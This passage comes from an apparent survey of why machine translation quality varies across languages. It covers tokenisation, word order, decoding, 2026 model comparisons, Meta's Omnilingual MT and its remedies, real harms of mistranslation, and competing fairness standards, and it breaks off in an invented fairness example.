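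| Tokenisation algorithm | Some algorithms follow the meaningful parts of words more closely than others. |
| Vocabulary size relative to data | With too little text, the vocabulary fills up with oddities of the sample and the model learns rare tokens badly. Vocabularies had 32,000 entries in two tests and 50,000 in the other. |
| Content of the texts | Languages are comparable only if their training texts are similar. The Goldfish models learned from different texts in each language. |
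| Measure of performance | Perplexities in different languages are not on the same scale. |

Poelman and colleagues illustrate the problem with perplexity using the Spanish sentence *Sabe jugar al ajedrez*. A translator could write "Do you know how to play chess" or "Can you play chess". If the Spanish sentence has a perplexity of 20 and the English versions have perplexities of 22 and 18, the translator's choice determines which language looks easier.

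Poelman and colleagues also object that the test of where tokenisers cut words checked only one boundary per word, usually the one between the stem and its suffixes. Turkish *arabaları* consists of *araba* ("car"), *-lar* (plural) and *-ı* (object). A tokeniser that produces *araba* and *ları* gets a perfect score, although it leaves two suffixes joined. So does one that splits an English word into single letters. They therefore checked every boundary in words with at least three parts. In Hungarian, the tokeniser cut at 71% of the boundaries after the stem but only 44% of those between suffixes. Agglutinative words have more boundaries between suffixes, so the original test may have missed the boundaries where tokenisation does the most damage. Even with every boundary counted, neither group of languages consistently did better.

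The Goldfish models differed from the earlier ones in their languages, tokenisers and training text, as well as in how much text each language received. Any of these differences could have shrunk the gap, so the effect of byte premiums is still unknown. To isolate it, Poelman and colleagues propose training two models of each language that are identical except that only one gets extra text to match the language's byte premium.

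The premiums give another reason for doubt. Turkish, Finnish and Hungarian are standard examples of agglutinative languages, but their premiums are only 1.04, 1.06 and 1.02. French, a fusional language, has a premium of 1.17, so the adjustment gives French more extra text than Turkish and can hardly explain why models would do worse in Turkish. Some agglutinative languages, such as Tamil and Georgian, do have high premiums, but mainly because of their scripts. If the adjustment closed the gap, much of that gap was probably due to script.

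Poelman and colleagues suggest a different explanation. They count how many different tokens can follow a given token within a word. The average is 2.1 in English, 4.0 in German and 7.1 in Finnish. More possible continuations should make the next token harder to predict. The measure also avoids dividing languages sharply into fusional and agglutinative, since Lithuanian, a fusional language, scores almost the same as agglutinative Estonian. The explanation remains a hypothesis because they did not test whether the measure predicts how well models perform.

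All of this evidence concerns predicting text in one language. For translation, Hirak and colleagues compared 11 measures of word structure in the target language with NLLB-200's chrF++ scores. Only two correlated significantly with quality, both of them measures of the average information content of words. One is calculated from dictionary forms, so grammatical endings don't affect it. In their regressions, the variety of word forms had a significant effect for Tower+ but not for NLLB-200. Complex words may make translation somewhat harder, but the evidence is much less consistent than for word order.

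### Free word order and case endings

Word order can vary in Russian because case endings mark the subject and object, while English marks them by word order. Real languages with free word order differ from English in many other ways, so Bisazza, Üstün and Sportel (2021), in *On the Difficulty of Translating Free-Order Case-Marking Languages*, created artificial versions of English that differed only in word order and case marking.

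They took 1.9 million English–French sentence pairs from the European Parliament and rearranged the English side. Some versions had a fixed order, such as subject-object-verb. In others, a program chose one of the six possible orders at random for each sentence. Some of the free-order versions also had artificial case endings, either clear ones or ambiguous ones that showed only whether a noun was singular or plural. The French side stayed the same, so BLEU scores could be compared across versions.

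Bisazza and colleagues trained a separate encoder-decoder model on each version. They tested the models on ordinary parliamentary sentences and on 7,200 short sentences that still make sense when the subject and object are swapped, such as "The president thanks the minister". They scored the translations of the swappable sentences with RIBES, which measures whether the translated words are in the right order, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

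| Version of English | BLEU, ordinary sentences | RIBES, swappable sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order (average of four) | 37.8 | 97.6 |
| Free order, no case endings | 37.5 | 74.1 |
| Free order, ambiguous endings | 37.3 | 84.4 |
| Free order, clear endings | 37.3 | 98.1 |

Free word order made almost no difference on ordinary sentences, because the meanings of the words usually reveal their roles. If a sentence mentions a teacher, a letter and reading, a reader hardly needs the order. On the swappable sentences, the model without case endings had to guess, as a person would. Clear endings solved the problem. Ambiguous endings helped only partly, and about half of the world's languages with case endings have some such ambiguity.

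The position of the verb did not matter either. English with the verb at the end scored 37.9 BLEU, compared with 37.7 for the usual order, although French puts the verb in the middle. With this much data, a difference in word order between source and target was not a serious obstacle in itself, so reordering alone is less likely to explain the correlation between syntactic distance and translation quality.

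The results changed when the models had less text. With 100,000 sentence pairs, the fixed-order version was clearly better on the swappable sentences, even when the free-order version had clear endings. With 10,000 pairs, adding endings to the free-order version lowered its scores, probably because the endings multiplied the word forms and left fewer examples of each. A fixed-order version with the same endings did better than the free-order one, so free order itself also lowered scores. The pattern was similar when the target language was Czech or Dutch. Free-order languages may therefore need more data to reach the same quality, and many of them have little data available.

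These experiments altered only the source language, so they show how well a model interprets free word order but not how well it writes a language that has it.

### Writing verb-final languages from left to right

A model that translates into a head-final language has to write many words before the word they depend on. For example, it could translate "The teacher examined the letter" into Turkish as *Öğretmen mektubu inceledi* ("examined the letter") or, more loosely, as *Öğretmen mektuba baktı* ("looked at the letter"). The two verbs require different endings on the word for "letter", so the model must choose the ending before it writes the verb.

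Suppose that after *Öğretmen*, the model gives *mektuba* a probability of 0.55 and *mektubu* 0.45. The most likely verb after *mektuba* is *baktı*, with 0.5, and the most likely one after *mektubu* is *inceledi*, with 0.8. If the model always takes the most probable next word, it writes *mektuba baktı*, which has a total probability of 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275. It misses the better translation, *mektubu inceledi*, which has a probability of 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36, because it has already chosen *mektuba*. Beam search with a width of two keeps both beginnings and finds the more probable sentence.

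If early commitment is a serious problem, a wider beam should help most in head-final languages. Hirak and colleagues had NLLB-200 translate from English into 124 languages with beam widths of 1, 3, 5 and 7. About half the languages got their best chrF++ score with a width of 7, and the rest with a narrower beam.

For the 364 language pairs in their regressions, they then calculated how much increasing the width from 1 to 7 raised chrF++ and the probability the model assigned to its own translation. The probability rose more for head-final targets, for targets with a greater variety of word forms, and for genetically distant pairs. None of these features predicted the gain in chrF++. The equation explained 53% of the variation in probability gains but only 9% of the variation in chrF++ gains.

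The link with head-final order is fairly reliable. Unlike the link with the variety of word forms, it would remain significant even under the worst-case correction for having only 52 target languages. Head-final order also predicted probability gains for Tower+, though more weakly.

A narrow search therefore misses more probable sentences in head-final languages, as the idea of early commitment predicts. But finding those sentences did not measurably improve the translations, so early commitment is probably not the main reason these languages score low. Languages with less web text gained more in probability but less in chrF++, perhaps because a model that has learned a language badly assigns high probabilities to bad sentences. If so, searching more thoroughly for probable sentences is little use. A width of 7 is also a limited test, since the seven candidates often share the same opening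 words.

A separate experiment on predicting text also suggests that head-final order is not difficult in itself. Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, trained small models on rearranged text in ten European languages. The probability of choosing a particular rearrangement π was proportional to

exp(−θ · d)

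where d is the number of swaps of neighbouring words needed to restore the original order. "Robot the paints cat the" needs two. A large positive θ leaves sentences intact, θ = 0 makes every order equally likely, and a large negative θ reverses them. Every sentence of the same length received the same rearrangement, so the new order followed a rule that a model could in principle learn.

Irregular word order made the text harder to predict in all ten languages, but reversing the sentences made very little difference. A reversed English sentence puts the object before the verb and "in" after "the house", much as Japanese does, so it should have been much harder to predict if left-to-right prediction were poorly suited to head-final order. However, reversed English still differs from Japanese, and predicting text does not involve matching a translation to a source sentence.

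As a group, languages with free word order, such as Czech and Finnish, were no more robust to irregular word order than English or French. Simple vocabulary statistics, such as the share of a text made up of its most common words, explained the differences between languages better. At a given degree of shuffling, they accounted for 79% of these differences on average, though this figure is uncertain because it is based on only ten languages.

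### Is any language inherently hard?

Nobody has shown that a real language is inherently hard to translate, meaning hard with any tokeniser, architecture or amount of data. Hindi needs 4.56 times as many tokens as English with one tokeniser but 1.34 times as many with another. Free word order with clear case endings lowers translation quality considerably when a model is trained on 10,000 sentence pairs, but hardly at all when it is trained on 1.9 million.

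Arnett and Bergen add that children learn their native language successfully whatever its word structure. This shows that the languages are learnable. But children hear speech in context, while a language model gets only text, so children's success is weak evidence that a particular kind of model will learn the languages equally well.

Difficulty that depends on a model's design can still be hard to remove. A developer can give Khmer more of a shared vocabulary, but if the vocabulary's size is fixed, other languages get less. More text would help with free word order, but a language with only 10,000 translated sentences is far short of the two million that would be enough.

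One kind of translation difficulty depends on the pair of languages rather than on either one alone, and no model design can remove it. English "did not read" does not show whether the speaker knows this directly or is inferring it, but Turkish requires a choice between *okumadı* (direct knowledge) and *okumamış* (inference). If the context does not make this clear, neither a person nor a model can know which form is right.

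## How far have newer models narrowed the gap?

On standard tests, the strongest general models of late 2026 translate many low-resource languages nearly as well as high-resource ones. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's Hunyuan team compared its new translation models with recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. The models translated sentences from FLORES-200 (an earlier release of FLORES+) between English and two groups of languages, 31 in the team's main set and 64 with fewer resources.

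AI judges graded the translations from 0 to 100, using a human translation as a reference. The TransRubric method averages the grades of two language models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5, which also list the errors they find. The GEMBA method uses the grade of a third model, GPT-OSS. Each score below covers both directions of translation.

| Model | TransRubric, 31 main languages | TransRubric, 64 lower-resource | GEMBA, 31 main languages | GEMBA, 64 lower-resource |
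|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 93.2 | 90.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.2 | 93.8 | 91.8 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.6 | 94.1 | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| Hy-MT3 30B | 94.8 | 92.7 | 91.4 | 87.2 |
| Hy-MT2 30B | 92.1 | 67.8 | 90.9 | 67.4 |
| Tower+ 72B | 80.3 | 55.8 | 78.4 | 53.0 |

The two older translation models, Hy-MT2 and Tower+, score 23 to 25 points lower on the lower-resource languages. The difference is less than 4 points for the general models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This contrast somewhat exaggerates the progress, because Tower+ officially supports only 22 languages and Hy-MT2 only 38.

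The judges may also be unreliable in the languages that matter most here. For translation between Mandarin and five other languages of China, including Tibetan and Uyghur, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 92 under TransRubric and 72 under GEMBA. The Hunyuan team compared TransRubric's two judges with human annotators only for Chinese and English. One of those judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, is also one of the models being scored. When it reasons before answering, it ranks first overall under TransRubric but fourth under GEMBA, so it may score its own translations too highly. Some models may also have trained on FLORES-200, which has been public since 2022.

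### Harder tests for high-resource languages

For the largest languages, the usual tests have become too easy to distinguish between good systems. Many of these tests come from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which sets new texts each year for a competition between systems. The organisers' 2025 report, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets".

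In *North Small Translate*, a report from the AI company Cohere, Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) measured how much difficulty remains by having people mark the errors that one strong system made on the WMT texts of 2024 and 2026. The table gives the share of passages with at least one major error for each language, ordered from highest to lowest in 2026.

| Language | 2024 texts | 2026 texts | Change in percentage points |
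|---|---|---|---|
| German | 22.9% | 37.1% | +14.2 |
| Spanish | 14.2% | 34.9% | +20.7 |
| Arabic | 19.7% | 34.9% | +15.2 |
| Japanese | 14.6% | 28.9% | +14.3 |
| Korean | 29.9% | 19.3% | −10.6 |
| Chinese | 14.4% | 18.1% | +3.7 |
| Portuguese | 6.6% | 17.5% | +10.9 |
| French | 7.6% | 13.9% | +6.3 |
| Italian | 11.9% | 11.5% | −0.4 |
| Average | 15.8% | 24.0% | +8.2 |

In the 2024 test, about one passage in six still contained a major error, so Kocmi and colleagues are generous in calling it nearly solved for high-resource languages. On the 2026 texts, the share was nearly one in four. The two evaluations took place in different months with partly different annotators, which may account for some of the increase.

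Error rates have no clear relationship with distance from English. German, English's closest relative in the table, has the highest error rate on the 2026 texts. The five Indo-European languages average 23% on those texts and the other four average 25%. On the 2024 texts, the averages were 13% and 20%. Both differences are weak evidence of an effect of distance, because there are only nine languages and each had separate annotators.

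An AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, also graded 16 systems on the 2026 texts. Fourteen of them scored higher on average for the languages of the Middle East and Asia than for those of Europe, possibly because the European group contains more languages with little text. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 88 for the Middle Eastern and Asian languages and 74 for the European ones. These results suggest that models can now translate well into a language far from English if it has enough text, but scores for different target languages are hard to compare.

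Scores that rely on the 2026 reference translations need particular care. According to WMT (2026), any references are machine translations that people have corrected or software has selected and reviewed. A system could therefore gain points by resembling the one that produced the reference. The Hunyuan team used references for its own WMT scores and left out translation from English into Ligurian, Ladin and Northern Sami, three of the smallest languages in the competition.

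### Does a larger model close the gap?

Sayeedi, Alam and colleagues (2025) asked in *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* whether family relationships between languages matter less in larger models. They tested open-weight models on 24 translation directions, grouped by whether both languages belong to the same branch of a family.

| Model size | BLEU, same branch | BLEU, different | Gap | COMET, same branch | COMET, different | Gap |
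|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 7 billion parameters) | 10.4 | 6.2 | 4.2 | 0.512 | 0.407 | 0.105 |
| Medium (7 to 30 billion) | 21.0 | 15.0 | 6.0 | 0.662 | 0.574 | 0.088 |
| Large (over 30 billion) | 29.1 | 25.1 | 4.0 | 0.812 | 0.763 | 0.049 |

Sayeedi and colleagues conclude that family distance strongly predicts quality for small and medium models, and that the gap shrinks in large ones. COMET scores support this, since the gap halves from small models to large ones. BLEU scores support it less well. The paper reports that the BLEU gap fell from 6.0 in medium models to 4.0 in large ones, but the gap in small models was only 4.2. In relative terms, however, the gap clearly narrowed, as the BLEU score for the more distant pairs rose from 60% of the same-branch score to 86%.

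The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of language distance. German–English is the only pair on the published list from a single branch, so the same-branch scores apparently describe one pair with an enormous amount of text. The other group includes Gujarati and Kazakh, which have much less. Sayeedi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for the resources available in each language. Their small and large models also come from different developers and differ in training data. The shrinking gap could mean that large models handle unfamiliar grammar better, or that they were trained on more Gujarati text.

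### Omnilingual MT

Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have far less text than any of those. Omnilingual MT, which Alastruey and colleagues built at Meta, is the most ambitious attempt to translate them.

The training data combine many sources because no single one covers enough languages. Web pages and PDF files supplied ordinary text in more than 2,000 languages, capped at 50,000 documents per language so that the languages with the most text would not dominate. Bible translations covered about 1,600 languages and dictionary entries about 1,000. The team also produced about 135 million sentence pairs by back-translation.

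The decoder-only version, OMT-LLaMA, is Llama 3 trained further on this material and then on examples of instructions. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces translations and training favours those with better automatic scores.

The encoder-decoder version, OMT-NLLB, has only 3 billion parameters and makes better use of text without translations. Its encoder already gives sentences with the same meaning similar vectors, whatever their language, so the decoder can learn from a Wolof sentence alone. The encoder turns the sentence into a vector, and the decoder is trained to reconstruct the sentence from it. This teaches the decoder to produce Wolof from a representation of meaning, as it must when translating from English. Scores rose in 105 of the 114 languages trained this way, and the average gain was 5.2 chrF++ points. In later stages, the decoder receives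 a vector for each token instead of one for the whole sentence.

Alastruey and colleagues tested the models on BOUQuET, a collection of paragraphs that linguists wrote in eight languages other than English and that now exists in 275 languages. These are the chrF++ scores by the resource level of the other language, using the five bands described at the start:

| Model | High | Mid | Low | Extremely low | Zero |
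|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Into English** | | | | | |
| OMT-LLaMA 8B | 65.1 | 53.5 | 38.7 | 27.6 | 21.6 |
| OMT-NLLB 3B | 64.0 | 56.1 | 37.4 | 28.4 | 23.2 |
| NLLB-200 | 61.5 | 52.4 | 32.1 | 25.5 | 22.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.0 | 39.8 | 27.5 | 21.6 | 20.6 |
| **From English** | | | | | |
| OMT-LLaMA 8B | 60.7 | 45.8 | 30.8 | 18.8 | 12.6 |
| OMT-NLLB 3B | 61.1 | 47.6 | 27.3 | 17.5 | 11.5 |
| NLLB-200 | 62.9 | 46.8 | 24.6 | 17.5 | 13.2 |
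| Llama 3 8B | 52.7 | 26.0 | 13.1 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

OMT-LLaMA improves on NLLB-200 mainly in the low-resource band, where it gains more than 6 points both into and from English. In the extremely low band it gains 2.1 points into English and 1.3 from English, and in the zero-resource band it scores slightly worse. For translation from English, the gap between the high and low bands narrowed from 38 points to 30, while the gap between the high and extremely low bands narrowed only from 45 to 42.

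The lowest scores are also hard to interpret. For languages that NLLB-200 does not support, it was made to translate into the closest language that it does support. On zero-resource languages, these substitutes scored 13.2 points, more than OMT-LLaMA's translations into the languages themselves. Scores at this level can reflect spellings that related languages share, and they don't show that a speaker would understand the translation.

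### Reading a language and writing it

To test far more languages, the team had the models translate the Gospel of John into English from 1,560 languages. OMT-LLaMA 8B conveyed the core meaning of most sentences for about 440 of them, OMT-NLLB for 416, and NLLB-200 for 221, counting a language if its average rating was above 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. With a stricter threshold of 3.5, each model managed only about 130 languages. The new models therefore make some 200 more languages roughly intelligible than NLLB-200 does, but they don't increase the number translated well.

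Alastruey and colleagues estimated human ratings for these Bible translations from MetricX scores, using the relationship between MetricX and human ratings on other texts. The test also favours models trained on the rest of the Bible. About 30% of the verses in John closely resemble verses elsewhere in the Bible, and the training data included the other books. The figure of 440 languages would probably be lower for news or conversation, given how badly Bible-trained models did on other subjects in the experiments by Khiu and colleagues.

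Translating from English into other languages is harder for models than translating into English. Earlier models' output is near random for all but their best 300 to 400 languages, compared with all but the best 1,200 or so for the new models. However, automatic scores can't measure whether output in these languages is grammatical or natural, so translations that score better than random may still be unusable.

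The difference arises because a model can use a language's resemblance to a related one to interpret it, but needs the exact forms to write it. A model trained on Portuguese but not Galician can probably translate *O profesor non leu a carta* ("The teacher did not read the letter") into English, since nearly every word resembles a Portuguese one and the model writes English well. To translate the sentence into Galician, it must produce *non* and *profesor* rather than the Portuguese *não* and *professor*. If it hasn't learned those forms, it will probably write Portuguese. Related languages can help a model write, but it must learn the exact forms from text in the language itself. This fits the translation barrier hypothesis, which is that many errors arise when a model turns a concept into a word in the target language.

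Human ratings provide the best evidence on how far the gap has narrowed. On a scale of 1 to 5, people rated translations by an OMT-LLaMA model and by the earlier model with the best automatic scores, in 57 translation directions. In this table, "high" means at least 1 million parallel sentences and "low" means fewer.

| Direction | Strongest earlier model | OMT-LLaMA | Number of directions |
|---|---|---|---|
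| High to high | 3.45 | 4.03 | 16 |
| High to low | 1.61 | 2.99 | 18 |
| Low to high | 2.69 | 3.26 | 15 |
| Low to low | 2.66 | 2.96 | 8 |

The earlier models scored 1.1 points lower when translating into low-resource languages than when translating out of them. The difference was 0.3 points for OMT-LLaMA. These figures are approximate because each group contains different languages. The earlier models scored higher when translating between two low-resource languages than from a high-resource language into a low-resource one, which probably reflects the choice of languages. The comparison excludes the closed models of late 2026.

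Some of the largest gains were in translation from Indonesian into Batak Angkola, from Spanish into Alacatlatzala Mixtec, and between French and Wolof. Both models mostly received the lowest possible rating for translation from Spanish into Tzotzil, a Mayan language of Mexico. Alastruey and colleagues describe the overall rise, from 2.67 to 3.38, as a change from "useless" to "useful" in many translation directions, though a "really good" translation would score 4.

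They also found that translation generally didn't improve when they replaced English with a large language from the same region, such as Spanish for Basque, Catalan and many Native American languages. Average chrF++ was 32.8 from English and 30.0 from the regional languages. Replacing English as the target often made translation harder, while replacing it as the source mattered much less. The difficulty therefore seems to depend more on the language the model must write than on how well the two languages match. This agrees with what Hirak and colleagues found for head-final languages, but the comparison is a weak test of distance because Spanish is unrelated to Basque or Tzotzil.

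### Which remedies work?

Specialised training has produced the largest gains. Between Hy-MT2 and Hy-MT3, the team expanded coverage from 38 languages to 102. In the 30-billion-parameter version, the TransRubric score for the 64 lower-resource languages paired with English rose from 68 to 93, while the score for the main languages rose by less than 3 points. In the smallest version, with 1.8 billion parameters, the lower-resource score rose from 27 to 77. Neither the grammar of these languages nor the size of the models had changed, so inadequate training must have caused much of the earlier gap. Similarly, the 1-billion-parameter version of Alastruey and colleagues' model slightly outscored the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on BOUQuET.

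**New parallel data** can help even in small amounts. For the MeDLEy collection, linguists wrote 605 paragraphs to cover 61 grammatical functions, such as expressing location. "In my house" needs a preposition in Spanish but a case ending in Marathi, so a model can learn from its translation how a language expresses location. Professionals translated the paragraphs into 109 low-resource languages, working from Spanish, Swahili or another large language if they knew it better than English.

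Alastruey and colleagues trained two models on MeDLEy and tested them on five African languages, including Wolof and Yoruba. When translating from English, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 8.5 to 22.3 chrF++ points, and when translating into English, it improved from 14.5 to 23.2. NLLB-200, which already supports these languages, gained 4 points into English, reaching 43.4, and lost about 1 point from English. A few thousand good sentences therefore help a model that hardly knows a language, but they cannot replace broader training.

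**Vocabulary extension** adds tokens for words and word pieces that the original tokeniser breaks up. The team doubled Llama 3's vocabulary to 256,000 tokens and changed the rules for dividing text into words. An average FLORES+ sentence then took 45 tokens instead of 81. To measure the effect on translation, they trained two versions of a 1-billion-parameter model on the same data mixture, one with each vocabulary.

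| chrF++ from English | High | Mid | Low | Extremely low | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vocabulary | 39.0 | 17.0 | 12.2 | 12.7 | 17.8 |
| Extended vocabulary | 41.2 | 23.2 | 16.7 | 15.5 | 22.5 |

The average for translation into English rose less, from 35.9 to 38.7. This experiment is more direct evidence that tokenisation affects translation than the regressions by Hirak and colleagues, which found no significant effect of tokens per word. But it doesn't isolate the effect of splitting words, because the extended vocabulary also adds parameters to the model. Both versions also trained for the same number of steps, and shorter token sequences probably let the extended version read more text.

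Retrieval searches a database for sentences similar to the one being translated and adds them to the prompt with their translations. Across 56 translation directions, it raised OMT-LLaMA's chrF++ by 2.3 points where the database had at least 30,000 examples for the direction and by 0.5 points where it had fewer.

The team also compared retrieval with further training on the 20 languages that OMT-LLaMA found hardest. Both methods used the same parallel examples.

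| Model | chrF++ from English | chrF++ into English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 20.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with both remedies | 20.1 | 27.9 |
| OMT-LLaMA 8B | 24.1 | 29.9 |
| OMT-LLaMA 8B with further training | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| OMT-LLaMA 8B with retrieval | 26.8 | 36.2 |
| OMT-LLaMA 8B with both remedies | 29.3 | 36.7 |

Further training mainly helps the model translate into these languages, and retrieval mainly helps it translate from them. Even with both, Llama 3.1 scores below OMT-LLaMA without them. Adding languages later closes only part of the gap, so developers who want good coverage need to include many languages early in training.

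**Reranking** means generating several translations and choosing among them. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly refine its translation to create a pool of candidates. Other language models then compared the candidates in pairs, and the one with the most votes won. On the 2025 WMT texts, this worked clearly better than grading each candidate separately. In a related approach, Cohere's model looks for errors in its own draft and corrects them, which raised its average score on the 2026 texts from 83.6 to 84.4.

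Reranking and reinforcement learning both depend on a model that can recognise a good translation. When Kocmi and colleagues used an AI judge to guide reinforcement learning, quality fell in a few low-resource languages, which they attribute to the judge's weakness in those languages. Reranking is therefore likely to help least in the languages that have the worst translations.

### Has the effect of distance shrunk?

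Higher scores for low-resource languages do not by themselves show that language distance matters less than before, because each resource band contains languages both close to English and far from it. OMT-LLaMA scores about 6 points higher than NLLB-200 when translating from English into languages in the low-resource band. If half of those languages were close to English and half distant, the average could rise by 6 points because every language gained 6, or because the close ones gained 12 and the distant ones nothing. The effect of distance would be unchanged in the first case and larger in the second. The effect shrinks only if distant languages gain more than close ones with similar amounts of text, and none of these results are broken down this way.

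Similarity to a high-resource language still seems to matter. Alastruey and colleagues found that OMT-LLaMA translated some languages with fewer than 1,000 parallel texts as well as much better-resourced ones. After inspecting these languages, the team suggested that they are very similar to high-resource languages and benefit from those languages' text. A few languages with more than a million parallel texts had poor results, possibly because the texts were low quality or covered too few subjects, or because the tokeniser handled a rare script badly.

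The strongest models score between 90 and 95 in nearly every language, so a ceiling effect may also hide the effect of distance, as it probably did for GPT-4's BERT similarity scores. Harder sentences can still reveal large gaps, such as Claude Fable 5's gap between German and Fijian in the round-trip translations by Burkert and colleagues, though the shortage of Fijian text could also explain that gap.

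## When is unequal translation quality unfair to a language community?

A translation error does the most damage when people act on it without being able to check it, as can happen in asylum cases, police searches and hospitals. Courts and translators have traced some bad decisions to particular mistranslations. More often, researchers infer the harm only from evidence that models translate a language badly and that its speakers depend on them.

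### Documented and inferred harm

The clearest cases date from 2017. Facebook's software translated a Palestinian construction worker's Arabic greeting, "good morning", into Hebrew as "attack them". Israeli police arrested the man and questioned him for several hours. In Kansas, a police officer used Google Translate to ask a Spanish-speaking driver for permission to search his car. The Spanish sentence could also mean "Can I find the car?" A federal court excluded the drugs found in the search because the driver had not clearly consented. Both cases appear in The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026), a blog post by an interpreter with a stake in the argument.

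In two asylum cases, a single mistranslated word affected the decision. According to Above the Law (2023), a translation tool changed "I" to "we" in an Afghan woman's statement. The statement then seemed to contradict her earlier account, and a judge rejected her claim. Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions* describes a Spanish speaker whose father had abused her. She called him *mi jefe*, a colloquial term for a father, but software translated it as "my boss", and she did not get asylum at first.

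There is less evidence from 2025 and 2026. NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, dropped an AI subtitle service after a mistake in February 2025 over the name of the Senkaku Islands, which both Japan and China claim. In a UK asylum decision of October 2026, a judge noticed that a witness's letter ended with a chatbot's offer to adapt it further. The witness had written the letter in Arabic and used ChatGPT to translate it. Lee (2026), in *AA v SOSHD*, reports that the witness's daughter had checked the translation and that nobody argued for giving the letter less weight. The case therefore documents no harm from machine translation.

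According to Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation*, inconsistencies created by machine translation often lead to asylum refusals. The organisation, whose translators help to appeal such refusals, does not say how many there have been. They would be hard for anyone outside the immigration agencies to count, since the news outlet Context found in 2023 that the extent of machine translation in US immigration cases was unclear.

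Apart from the Afghan case, all these errors involve Arabic, Spanish or Japanese, which have plenty of digital text. They show that people can lose their liberty or their asylum claim because of a mistranslation, but not that the harm grows with a language's distance from English. Harm to speakers of small languages may be harder to find. To find an error, someone who knows both languages has to compare the texts, and few people can do that for Mam, a Mayan language of Guatemala.

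For speakers of such languages, the best-documented recent harm is having no translation at all. *The Constitution promises an interpreter for fair trials* (Little) describes two Mam-speaking farmworkers whom US immigration officers detained in Oregon in October 2025. Without an interpreter, they signed papers they did not understand. Since August 2025, people attending US asylum interviews have had to bring their own interpreters. Fresnoland (2026) reports that advocates could not find an interpreter for a detained speaker of an Indigenous language, and that relatives eventually helped his lawyers explain his rights.

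In health care, most of the evidence concerns errors in translated text, from which researchers infer harm to patients. Kong, Fernandez and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on instructions for patients leaving an emergency department. At least 90% of the sentences were accurate in Spanish and Chinese, but a smaller share were accurate in Russian. The potential for clinical harm was 6% or less. According to a February 2026 Stanford paper, summarised in Slator's *Why Medical AI Translation Validation Should be Different*, models such as GPT-4o do very well in Spanish but are unreliable in Haitian Creole.

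The alternative to an imperfect translation is often English. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* cites a finding that only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English received their discharge instructions in that language. Professional translation commonly takes several days, according to *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*. Having a person correct a machine translation is a compromise, and in *Evaluating human in the loop strategies* (2025) it reduced the average translation time from 16.8 minutes to 7.1.

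Human interpreters are scarce and also make mistakes. Austin (2026) reports in *Court Interpreter Shortages Leave Defendants Waiting for Justice* that Cook County, which includes Chicago, has fewer than 30 full-time court interpreters. Durdiyeva (2026), in *Cultural, linguistic and procedural barriers to access to justice*, examined a random sample of 271 UK immigration and asylum decisions and found cases in which language errors had damaged an applicant's credibility. One judge had relied on an applicant's statement that he was happy with the interpreter, although the applicant spoke no English and could hardly have judged the interpreter's accuracy. Durdiyeva does not estimate how often such errors occur, so the study can't show whether people or machines interpret more accurately.

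### What extra tokens cost

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token. Languages whose words the tokeniser breaks into many pieces therefore cost more to translate:

cost = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

Suppose an output token costs five times as much as an input token, and someone translates an English text of 1,000 tokens. With Gemma 3's token premiums, the translation takes 1,410 tokens in French and 2,430 in Khmer, so the Khmer translation costs 1.6 times as much. With Mistral's tokeniser, the counts are 1,310 and 14,320, and the Khmer translation costs 9.6 times as much.

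Models generate tokens one after another, so the Khmer reader also waits longer. Subscribers who pay a flat fee avoid the extra charge but may reach a usage limit sooner. These disadvantages follow from the token counts and the way companies charge, but they are not evidence that anyone has gone without a translation as a result.

### Rival standards of fairness

The simplest standard, equal quality, requires a model to translate every language equally well. It is most persuasive for courts and public services. People do not choose their first language, and an asylum claim should not be more likely to fail because the applicant speaks Pashto instead of Spanish. But a model that translated every language equally badly would also meet this standard.

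A minimum usable level avoids that problem. If a Somali-speaking patient can tell from the instructions how much medicine to take, a better-written Spanish version does the patient no harm. What counts as usable depends on the purpose, since some errors that are acceptable in a chat message are unacceptable in a consent form. The choice of threshold also matters. In Omnilingual MT's Bible test, lowering the required rating by one point more than tripled the number of languages that passed.

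Developers with limited money may have to set priorities instead. Putting widely spoken languages first helps the most people, because even a slight improvement in Hindi reaches hundreds of millions. Developers could also prioritize by need, which helps those who are worst off. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this that Monojit Choudhury and Amit Deshpande proposed in 2021, which is to choose the model whose worst language scores highest. A low score is only a rough sign of need, though. Nearly all Catalan speakers in Spain can use Spanish instead, while the farmworkers in Oregon spoke no English and very little Spanish.

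Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025), in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, prefer equal opportunity to equal outcomes. To them, a fair model lets each language reach the quality that is realistic with the resources available. This standard is a good test of a developer's conduct because it holds developers responsible only for how well they use the text that exists. It is less attractive to speakers whose language has little text, since it treats the shortage as given.

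The same model can be fair by one of these standards and unfair by another. In this invented example, developers could replace an old model with model X or model Y. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the typical score is existing models' average in each language.

| Language | Speakers | Typical score | Old model | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 million | 90 | 80 | 95 | 83 |
| B | 10 million | 60 | 55 | 65 | 62 |
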